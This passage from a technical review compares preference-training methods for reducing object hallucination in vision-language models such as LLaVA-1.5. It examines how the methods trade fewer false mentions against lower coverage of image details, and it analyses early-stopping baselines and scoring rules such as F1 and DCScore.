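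The comparison can't establish that, because the two data sets also differ in how carefully they were checked. The experiment follows the pilot study's setup, in which only LLaVA-1.5-7B received the verifiers' list of errors. Lim and colleagues report no second check of GPT-4V's responses. GPT-4V's captions also mention absent objects, so some of its "preferred" responses probably contained errors that the checking loop would have caught. In RLAIF-V's experiments, changing only the judging method more than doubled the hallucination rate, so a difference in checking could account for much of the gap here.

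AVES-DPO's ablation roughly shows how much the verifiers matter when LLaVA-1.5-7B writes all the corrections. With the full system, 12.2% of COCO captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 16.6% with the detectors alone and 19.8% with the Qwen3-VL models alone. These differences are much smaller than the 26 points between self-correction and GPT-4V. But even the weaker versions checked each corrected caption, so the ablation doesn't measure the effect of removing that check.

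The comparison also leaves out coverage. GPT-4V may have taught the model to mention more objects, which would give it more chances to be wrong. After self-correction, by contrast, coverage fell by about ten points. Without coverage figures for both models, it's impossible to tell how much of the lower hallucination rate comes from mentioning fewer objects.

Lim and colleagues' other evidence is a plot of likelihood margins after training. The margins for self-corrections had shifted well above zero, so the model now assigned higher probability to its corrected captions than to the originals. For GPT-4V's corrections, Lim and colleagues describe the margins as centred near zero in one place and mostly negative in another. If they did end near zero, training had moved them a long way, because they started clearly negative. A low final margin suggests that the model was still no more likely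 to write GPT-4V's corrections than the originals, but it doesn't prove that the model learned little from those pairs, because the DPO loss depends on how far the margin moves from its starting point.

Lim and colleagues describe their data as "derived from the model's intrinsic knowledge", and their results table lists the source of feedback as "Self". This is true of the wording, but the information that there is no frisbee came from two detectors, and the information that the bench is brown came from two vision-language models more than four times the size of the one in training. AVES-DPO avoids proprietary models, but it still depends on outside systems that recognize image details more accurately than the target model.

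A fairer test would give GPT-4V the same list of errors and the same instructions to preserve the original sentences, then apply the same checks to its output. If the gap remained, authorship would be a much more convincing explanation.

### The 13-billion-parameter model

Training on self-written pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 31.0% to 17.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on MME, a broad test of perception and recognition, from 1528.0 to 1363.6. Lim and colleagues call this a "slight performance decline", though the score fell by about 11%. The 7B model's MME score rose from 1455.7 to 1491.1.

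They suggest that the larger model became more cautious and relied less on its background knowledge. This could explain why its scores fell for recognising celebrities (from 168.2 to 127.4) and artworks (from 124.3 to 101.8). It fits the largest drop less well, because that was in reading text in images, which mostly requires looking at the picture. That score fell from 132.5 to 72.5, more than a third of the total loss. Scores on questions about position also fell.

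Training on the model's own text doesn't always cause this damage. In the same test, the 13B model trained with SENTINEL, another method that uses pairs written by the model itself, scored 1520.4. The paper doesn't identify what caused the difference.

### Correcting a description as the model writes it

SENTINEL chooses between possible next sentences instead of asking the model to revise a finished caption, so that an early mistake doesn't lead to others. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations become more frequent as a caption gets longer. When they removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer hallucinations too.

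In SENTINEL, the target model samples several candidates for the next sentence of a caption, stopping each at the full stop. If the caption so far is "A dog stands beside a person on a bench," the candidates might include "A bicycle leans against the bench" and "The dog is waiting for a frisbee." A parser extracts the objects from each candidate, and SENTINEL then uses Grounding DINO and YOLO-World to check whether they appear in the photograph. If both detectors find every object in a sentence, it can become the preferred response. If both miss the same object, the sentence can become the rejected response. SENTINEL ignores objects that only one detector finds.

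Where possible, the preferred sentence also mentions something already in the caption, such as the bench. The method then adds that sentence to the caption and samples again, so each pair contains two continuations of the same accurate text. The loss is DPO, with this shared text as part of the prompt.

Peng and colleagues collected 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 Visual Genome images, without using the images' annotations. After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. With the same number of pairs made from complete captions, it fell only to 10.1%, even though the target model had also written those captions. The rate also depended on the text used as context, at 8.6% with the model's ordinary output and 14.3% with text containing hallucinations.

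SENTINEL also improved newer models, which not every method has done. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 15.0% to 4.7%. In Lim and colleagues' tests, which used different prompts and images, SENTINEL and AVES-DPO scored almost the same on COCO captions, at 12.6% and 12.2%. SENTINEL used no larger vision-language model, and its only outside tools were a parser and two detectors.

### A test of wording alone

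Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of style separately, which the GPT-4V comparison did not do. They had GPT-4 reword both sentences in each of their 8,600 pairs, with instructions to keep all the information and add nothing. This should have changed the style but not the facts, errors or labels. The table compares the effect of this rewording with the effect of changes to the checking.

| Change to SENTINEL's pairs | Object HalBench, response level, before | After |
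|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewords both sentences | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Objects in dispute count as hallucinated | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Objects in dispute count as present | 4.3% | 10.3% |
| YOLO-World checks alone | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO checks alone | 6.6% | 14.3% |

With both detectors, the rate is 6.6% in one experiment and 4.3% in the others, so only differences within a row are comparable. Rewording raised the rate by half a percentage point, which is one or two descriptions in a test of 300. Every change to the checking raised it by at least four points.

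The rewording result mainly suggests that style has little effect on hallucination, at least when both responses in a pair change together, though Peng and colleagues present it as evidence for keeping the model's own style. According to the paper's plots, the model was clearly less likely to produce the reworded sentences, yet training on them removed nearly as many hallucinations as training on the original pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the view that DPO can't learn from text the model would rarely write.

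Style may matter more for other abilities. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual conversation, the original pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 31.1 to 32.6, while the reworded pairs raised it only to 31.3.

The experiment also has limits. Each pair was only a sentence long, and the text before it was still the model's own. GPT-4 reworded both sides, so the pairs had no consistent difference in style for the model to exploit. There is such a difference when a correction by GPT-4V is paired with the model's original caption.

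ViPSy's results seem to conflict with this, because training went much worse when stronger models wrote both responses. But those models also chose what to mention and made their own errors, whereas GPT-4's rewording kept LLaVA-1.5's content and errors. Together, the two experiments suggest that a mismatch in content or kinds of error does more harm than a mismatch in phrasing.

Text from outside the model can also help when combined with the model's own. Training on HA-DPO's pairs, which GPT-4 had reworded, lowered the hallucination rate to 37.0%. Adding 6,000 SENTINEL pairs lowered it to 8.0% and raised the MM-Vet score to 33.5, higher than with SENTINEL pairs alone.

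### Replacing the outside verifier

Two methods from September 2025 are meant to work without outside checking. One, *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, breaks the model's description into separate facts, turns each into a yes/no question and asks the same model the questions. It then builds preference pairs based on how well the description agrees with the answers.

Comparing a model's long description with its short answers to direct questions can expose a mistake such as a frisbee that appears in the description but not in the image, if the model answers "no" when asked about it directly. This depends on the short answers being more accurate than the description. If the model wrongly answers "no" about a visible object, as with the spoon in Si and colleagues' example, a description that mentions the object will look inconsistent, and training could discourage the model from mentioning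 it.

The other method is APASI (Autonomous Preference Alignment via Self-Injection), introduced by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*. It takes the model's description as the preferred response, without looking for mistakes in it, and has the model make a worse version. The label is correct as long as the second version contains more hallucinations than the first.

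The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, 67.9% of hallucinated objects were among the five objects that most often appear alongside something that was really in the image. APASI therefore goes through all the model's descriptions and counts which objects it mentions together. Hallucinations also tend to come late in a description, so later sentences are more likely to be replaced. For a description of *L* sentences, the weight of sentence *k* is

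$$w_k = 1 + \frac{k-1}{L}$$

APASI never replaces the first sentence. With five sentences, the other four have weights of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, so the second has a 20% chance of being chosen for replacement and the last has a 30% chance. At the standard setting, APASI replaces about a fifth of the sentences.

For the park description, APASI might pick a frisbee, because its counts show that the model often mentions frisbees with dogs. It fills in a template to get an opening such as "There is a frisbee" and has the model finish the sentence without seeing the image. The result might be "There is a frisbee on the grass, ready for the dog to catch." APASI replaces one of the original sentences with this one and uses the altered description as the rejected response.

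Training on 23,000 such pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 51.0% to 38.1%. Three rounds of training, with fewer replacements each time, reduced it to 31.7%, and a single round on 130,000 pairs reduced it to 23.2%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, one round on its own version of the smaller data set reduced the share from 44.4% to 23.8%.

Lu and colleagues also tried other ways of altering the model's descriptions, and the kind of error made a considerable difference.

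| How APASI makes the rejected response | COCO captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Sentence about an object the model often mentions in such scenes | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| Only the object's name swapped, not the whole sentence | 49.6% |
| Sentence written without the image or a suggested object | 66.7% |

Swapping single words produced absurd descriptions, such as a man holding a car with long streamers, which the model would be unlikely to write. When the model was not given an object to mention, it sometimes wrote a true sentence, so the pair had no valid label and training made hallucination worse. The results support the idea that rejected responses should contain errors the model is likely to make.

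APASI takes images, prompts, sentence templates and lists of synonyms from outside. A newer synonym list lowered the rate from 38.1% to 31.7%. No person or model confirms that an inserted object is absent from the photograph, as APASI only makes sure that the original description doesn't mention it.

This could train the model to omit image details. The park photograph contains a backpack that the model tends to leave out. If the model often mentions backpacks with people on benches, APASI may insert "There is a backpack next to the person" as a supposed hallucination. DPO would then train the model to prefer the description that omits the real backpack. Such cases may not be rare, since LLaVA-1.5 leaves out many visible objects. Lu and colleagues don't report how often they occur or what happens to coverage.

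APASI was also tested with outside text as the preferred response. Using reference answers instead of the model's own descriptions left the hallucination rate at 38.1%, whereas outside preferred responses roughly doubled the rate in RLAIF-V and the classifier method. One likely reason for the difference is that the reference answers came from LLaVA-1.5's own fine-tuning data, so the model had already trained on them. Another is that APASI makes each rejected response by changing a sentence or so of the preferred one, so the two differ little in style. Adding POVID's 17,000 pairs, with errors written by GPT-4V, lowered the rate from 38.1% to 34.9%, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

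## Fewer false statements, fewer details mentioned

If the distributional mismatch makes models miss image details, methods that reduce it should make them mention more of them. Three papers report the coverage of LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER after preference training. Each also reports a baseline score for the original model, but these baselines differ slightly, so a score is comparable only with the baseline from the same paper.

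| Tested by | Training | Coverage | Change | Absent objects among those named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None | 51.6% | | 7.7% |
| | HA-DPO | 52.1% | +0.5 | 7.8% |
| | POVID | 51.3% | −0.3 | 7.4% |
| | RLAIF-V | 50.4% | −1.2 | 3.0% |
| | OPA-DPO without its fine-tuning step | 48.0% | −3.6 | 3.8% |
| | OPA-DPO | 47.9% | −3.7 | 2.2% |
| Lim and colleagues | None | 50.5% | | 7.1% |
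| | POVID | 50.2% | −0.3 | 7.1% |
| | SENTINEL | 43.7% | −6.8 | 2.9% |
| | AVES-DPO | 40.8% | −9.7 | 3.3% |
| Lee | None | 51.8% | | 7.5% |
| | POVID | 52.4% | +0.6 | 9.8% |
| | HA-DPO | 49.8% | −2.0 | 6.6% |
| | RLAIF-V | 50.0% | −1.8 | 3.0% |
| | CHAIR-DPO | 46.6% | −5.2 | 3.1% |
| | Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) | 45.1% | −6.7 | 4.4% |

CHAIR-DPO chooses its preference pairs with a reward based on the CHAIR score. HA-DPO gained coverage in one test and lost it in another, so changes of a point or two mean little. The larger changes are all losses. SENTINEL, AVES-DPO and CSR, which train the model on its own text, lost between 6.7 and 9.7 points of coverage. RLAIF-V also uses the model's own text but lost less than two points.

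### Coverage with and without the on-policy step

OPA-DPO allows the most direct test because Yang and colleagues ran its preference training with and without the fine-tuning step that makes the model more likely to produce GPT-4V's corrections.

| Model and training samples | Coverage with the step | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4,800 | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| 7B, 2,400 | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| 13B, 4,800 | 48.3% | 50.4% |
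| 13B, 2,400 | 49.8% | 49.7% |

The step lowered the hallucination rate in all four comparisons, but it never raised coverage by more than 0.1 points.

Fine-tuning alone, on text partly written by GPT-4V, raised coverage from 51.6% to 52.8% for the 7B model and from 51.9% to 54.1% for the 13B model. It also cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination by about a third for both models. DPO on the same responses then lowered coverage by 4.9 and 5.8 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the final models avoid uncertain statements and may leave out ambiguous details.

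With AVES-DPO, coverage fell further with every increase in training data.

| Preference pairs | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 32.5% |
| 600 | 48.3% | 23.2% |
| 1,300 | 46.3% | 18.8% |
| 2,600 | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| 5,200 | 40.8% | 12.6% |
| 8,100 | 38.7% | 11.0% |
| 10,900 | 37.8% | 10.1% |

Lim and colleagues recommend 5,200 pairs as the best balance and say this preserves informative content. That is generous, since coverage had already fallen by about a fifth, even though the model had added visible details to its corrected captions. Without a run that leaves out those additions, it's hard to say whether they helped a little or not at all.

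Some methods lose much less coverage than others for the same reduction in hallucination. With 2,600 pairs, AVES-DPO reached a hallucination rate of 16.1% and lost 6.1 points of coverage, while RLAIF-V reached 16.2% in Yang and colleagues' test and lost 1.2 points. In both methods, the target model wrote the preferred and rejected responses, so who wrote them can't explain the difference. RLAIF-V keeps the two responses about equally long, which may have helped, but no experiment isolates that effect.

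### Longer captions that name fewer objects

RLAIF-V's small drop in coverage on AMBER also partly reflects which objects AMBER lists. Lee also tested four publicly released models, all trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 500 COCO photographs. RLAIF-V's coverage fell by 12 points there, and the other three models also lost more on COCO than on AMBER. AMBER's list includes background such as floors, which a model can name with little risk of error, and this may explain some of the difference.

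RLAIF-V's captions averaged 93.4 words, compared with 89.7 for the original model, but named only 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Because the captions were similar in length, a reader comparing them might not notice that anything was missing.

Lee then asked how much of the reduction in hallucination the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. Lee added a constant, or bias, to the end token's score at every step, so that the end token became the most probable choice earlier. Suppose that after the second sentence the model gives the end token a probability of 0.05 and the word "In" a probability of 0.60. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 2.48, so a bias of 2.5 is enough to end the caption there.

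The bias doesn't affect any word before that point, so the result is the original caption cut short. Lee could therefore generate each caption once and work out where every possible bias would cut it. This works only if the model always picks its most probable token, as it did in these tests. For each trained model, Lee chose the bias that lowered the original model's coverage to the same level. To avoid fitting the bias to the test images, Lee chose it on half of the photographs and measured the result on the other half, then repeated this with different splits.

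| Model | Coverage on COCO | Words per caption | Captions with an absent object | The same for the original model, stopped at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.5% | 90 | 47.2% | |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 93 | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 78 | 14.0% | 18.6% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 75 | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 84 | 38.6% | 34.6% |

On this measure, ending LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses early worked as well as CSR or HA-DPO, without additional training. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO still did better than ending responses early.

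In Lee's main results, RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%. Early stopping lowered it to 7.7%, which is 61% of that improvement. It also achieved 77% of CHAIR-DPO's improvement and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V had lost little coverage, early stopping achieved only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement.

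RLAIF-V's captions are longer than the original model's, and almost twice as long as the shortened captions with the same coverage, so these percentages don't mean that the trained models hallucinate less because they stop sooner. Early stopping is a baseline here, a simple way to trade coverage for accuracy that a training method ought to beat. Matching the captions by length is a much weaker test, and accounted for at most 24% of the improvement, because the trained models' captions stayed long while naming fewer things.

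Asking for a brief description is a better low-effort alternative than early stopping. When Lee asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe each COCO image "briefly" instead of "in detail", CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while coverage fell only from 80.5% to 79.0%.

Jung and colleagues found the same trade-off on COCO in PAI and in other methods that change only how a model generates its text.

### Making the models write more

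If the trained models had just learned to stop before reaching the less obvious objects, making them continue should bring those objects back. Lee tested this by applying a negative bias of up to 10 to the end token. The results below use the bias that gave the highest coverage while keeping fewer than 5% of captions from reaching the 512-token limit.

| Model | Words per caption, before and after | Lost COCO coverage recovered | Lost AMBER coverage recovered |
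|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2% | 17% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 9% | 24% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 4% | 8% |

CHAIR-DPO's captions became 50% longer and gained 989 object mentions, but only 38 named a kind of object not already in the caption. In one case, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, though the caption had already mentioned the people and the cake.

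HA-DPO was the exception. It had lost only 4.5 points of coverage on COCO, and it recovered 58% of its loss there and 76% of its loss on AMBER. But when its coverage on COCO matched the original model's, 61% of its captions hit the token limit. Its hallucination rate was then no better than the original model's, counting each kind of object once per caption.

The other three models, then, have learned to write about other things or to say more about the objects they already mention, so longer captions would not include the missing objects.

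### Putting the missing objects back

Models trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed some objects in COCO photographs, but the original model's captions of the same photographs named about half of these. Lee used the original captions to add missing objects back without further training. For each kind of object that only the original model named, the procedure checks the log-probability that model gave the object's name when first mentioning it. If this is above a threshold, the procedure adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's caption.

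In Lee's example, the original model had written "handbag" with a probability of 0.64 (a log-probability of −0.45). This was above the threshold for CHAIR-DPO of 0.18 (−1.71), so the procedure included the handbag without checking whether it was in the photograph.

Lee set the thresholds to match the original model's coverage on the first 500 photographs, then applied them to the second 500. In the hallucination rates below, each kind of object is counted once per caption.

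| Model | Coverage, before and after | Hallucination rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1% | 26.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% |

Restoring coverage also brought back most of the hallucinations. Between 55% and 59% of the added objects weren't in the photographs, according to COCO's annotations. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the restored captions were no better than the original model's captions cut to the same coverage. RLAIF-V's were still about three points better.

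A stricter threshold gave a better compromise, raising RLAIF-V's coverage to 72.3% with a hallucination rate of 12.1%. The original model, stopped at the same coverage, had a hallucination rate of 17.5%.

The procedure would be much more useful with a reliable check on each addition. Lee's counts imply that a perfect checker, removing only the false additions, would have left RLAIF-V with its restored coverage of 79.2% and a hallucination rate of about 7%. Real checkers make mistakes, so this is an upper limit on the benefit, but it suggests that the procedure could recover a good part of the lost coverage using only details the original model had already named.

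### Caution, or too little change

One interpretation is that training on the model's own text teaches it to avoid naming objects when its confidence is low. Lee's data support this quite well for RLAIF-V. On the second set of photographs, the original model named roughly 650 objects that RLAIF-V left out. About 250 of these (38%) were really there, compared with 73% of all the objects the original model named, so RLAIF-V had left out the less reliable ones.

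Answers to yes/no questions are similarly cautious. On POPE's questions about randomly chosen objects, RLAIF-V answered "yes" 33.5% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the original model, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee then subtracted a constant from the original model's score for "yes" so that it answered "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V. With this change, the two models' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other, and they gave the same answer to 97% of the questions.

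RLAIF-V became less likely to name objects in general, but it also became better at distinguishing objects that were in the photograph from those that weren't. Lee gave the trained models the original model's captions and measured the probability they assigned to each object word. RLAIF-V typically lowered the probability to about a thousandth of its former value for objects that weren't in the photograph, and to about a fifteenth for objects that were. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one.

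This doesn't fit CSR, whose coverage on COCO fell even further. CSR answered "yes" to POPE's questions almost exactly as often as the original model, and real objects in the original captions were as probable as before. Its captions may differ from the original ones in a way that means they never reach the sentence that would have mentioned the object.

POVID and HA-DPO may have preserved coverage only because their outside text hardly changed the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, neither method reduced hallucination by much, so there was little reason for coverage to change. Similarly, in Lim and colleagues' comparison, the pairs built from GPT-4V's corrections hardly lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER, so even unchanged coverage would be weak evidence in favour of outside text.

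When outside text does change the model, coverage can rise or fall. OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step changed the model a good deal, and coverage rose. With RLHF-V, which uses people's corrections, the 13B model covered only 46.1% of AMBER's objects (a figure Yang and colleagues took from another paper), compared with about 52% for the original 13B model. RLHF-V's hallucination rate was still 25.1%. Coverage seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on who wrote the text.

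### When it pays to mention an object

The scoring rule strongly affects this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model can either mention a bottle on the park bench or leave it out, and the bottle is there with probability *p*.

Because RLAIF-V's rule counts only false claims, mentioning the bottle changes the expected score by −(1 − *p*). This change is never positive, so the safest response mentions as little as possible.

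If the score is precision, the share of claims that are true, mentioning the bottle raises the expected score only when *p* is higher than the caption's current precision. In a caption with nine true claims out of ten, mentioning a bottle that is 80% likely to be there lowers the expected score slightly.

F1, which combines precision and coverage, is more forgiving. With *T* true objects named, *N* objects named in all and *M* objects in the annotations,

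$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{N+M}$$

Adding the bottle raises the numerator by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1, so it raises the expected F1 whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1.

The original model's F1 in Lee's tests was about 77%, which puts the break-even point at about 38%. Between 38.5% and 41.8% of the objects that only the original model named were correct, so leaving them out made almost no difference to F1. This fits Lee's finding that none of the four trained models had a significantly higher F1 than the original. Whether these models improved therefore depends on how much a user minds a missing object compared with a false one.

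### Scoring captions for completeness

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, propose a score called DCScore that applies the same idea to whole statements, so that colours, positions and actions count as well as objects. A language model breaks the caption into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. It then compares these with statements from a detailed description written by people, and GPT-4o checks each one against the image. If *P* is the set of statements in the caption, *P*<sub>true</sub> the true ones, *O* the reference statements and *Q* the overlap between caption and reference, then

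$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\mathrm{true}}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\mathrm{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\mathrm{true}} \setminus Q|}$$

The first score is precision. The second is recall, with credit for true statements that the reference description left out. DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one computed from all statements and one from only those that describe the image directly.

Suppose the reference for the park photograph contains eight statements. A caption contains five, of which three are in the reference, one is true but not in the reference (the bench is brown), and one is false (there is a frisbee). Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/9 and F1 is 0.57. Deleting the statement about the frisbee would raise F1 to 0.62. Adding the backpack, which is in the reference, would raise it to 0.67 even if the frisbee stayed. RLAIF-V's rule would reward the deletion but not the addition.

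On 500 captions, DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure, though the paper gives the number of annotators only as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder. Giving credit for true statements that are not in the reference raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.66.

Because of that credit, a caption can also raise its score without covering more of the reference statements. If the park caption added ten true but trivial statements about the grass and the sky, its F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.82, but it would still contain only three of the eight reference statements.

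Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on several of the data sets described above and tested it on DeCapBench, their set of 400 images scored with DCScore. Reducing hallucination didn't reliably produce better captions.

| Training data | COCO captions with an absent object | DCScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 24.5 |
| HA-DPO | 49.3% | 22.5 |
| POVID | 31.8% | 23.5 |
| CSR | 15.7% | 23.7 |
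| RLAIF-V | 8.5% | 28.2 |

CSR removed two thirds of the captions that mentioned objects absent from the image, but the overall score fell slightly. RLAIF-V improved both measures, which agrees with Lee's finding that RLAIF-V was the strongest of the four models at equal coverage.

### Rewarding detail during training

Ye and colleagues also built a training method, FeedQuill, that rewards detail as well as accuracy. Several open vision-language models check each statement in a set of sampled responses. One set of preference pairs favours the response with the higher share of true statements, and another favours the response with more statements of any kind. Each set trains its own reward model. The target model then writes captions for 100,000 images and learns from the combined reward through PPO:

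$$r = r_{\mathrm{precision}} + 0.5\, r_{\mathrm{richness}}$$

The richness reward counts statements without checking them against the image, so it doesn't measure coverage. Used alone, it made the model much worse.

| Reward | DCScore, LLaVA-1.5-7B | DCScore, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Precision only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Richness only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

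Precision alone barely improved scores on this measure, while the two together raised the smaller model's score by ten points. The share of its COCO captions that mentioned an absent object also fell, from 47.8% to 5.1%. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't have to come with poorer descriptions. Stronger models from 2024 improved too, with LLaVA-OneVision-7B rising from 43.5 to 55.7, slightly above GPT-4o's 53.4.

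These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because DCScore measures nearly the same things that the training rewards. The overlap is a little smaller because GPT-4o does the checking in the benchmark, while other models do it in training. The COCO results are more independent, but they cover only hallucination. Measuring coverage on COCO or AMBER would show whether the model names more of the objects in an image or just makes more true statements about the same few objects.

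One of FeedQuill's experiments bears directly on the mismatch. Ye and colleagues trained the reward models for LLaVA-1.5-13B on responses from different sources.

| Responses used to train the reward models | DCScore | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B's own | 26.3 | 75.1 |
| Other models' | 34.8 | 71.5 |
| Both | 37.7 | 78.3 |

Training on the model's own responses hardly improved its detailed captions, and most of the improvement came from using other models' responses. The other models included two from the newer LLaVA-1.6 series, which score higher on DeCapBench before any such training, so the reward models could learn from their responses what a more complete caption looks like.

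LLaVA-1.5-13B learned only from captions it wrote itself, and this outside text affected only the reward. This avoids the usual problem with training on text the model is unlikely to write, while still using descriptions more complete than its own. The experiment doesn't compare this method with DPO on the same responses, so it can't show how much this arrangement contributed.

By 2026, some researchers were using a version of this reward that includes recall. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) trains a captioning model with FeedQuill to compare with its own method. A judge breaks each caption into statements and uses the image to mark each one true or false, and the reward includes the F1 of precision and recall. Under such a reward, the model gains by mentioning a bottle it is only 50% sure of, as long as F1 counts each statement once and the bottle is something the caption should mention.

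It is hard to decide what a caption should mention. Measuring precision requires only the caption and the image, but measuring recall also requires a list of what is in the image. People can write such lists for a benchmark of 400 images, but hardly for the 100,000 that FeedQuill used in training. A list could be made with less work by pooling the true statements from several captions by the same model, but it would lack anything that none of them mentions.
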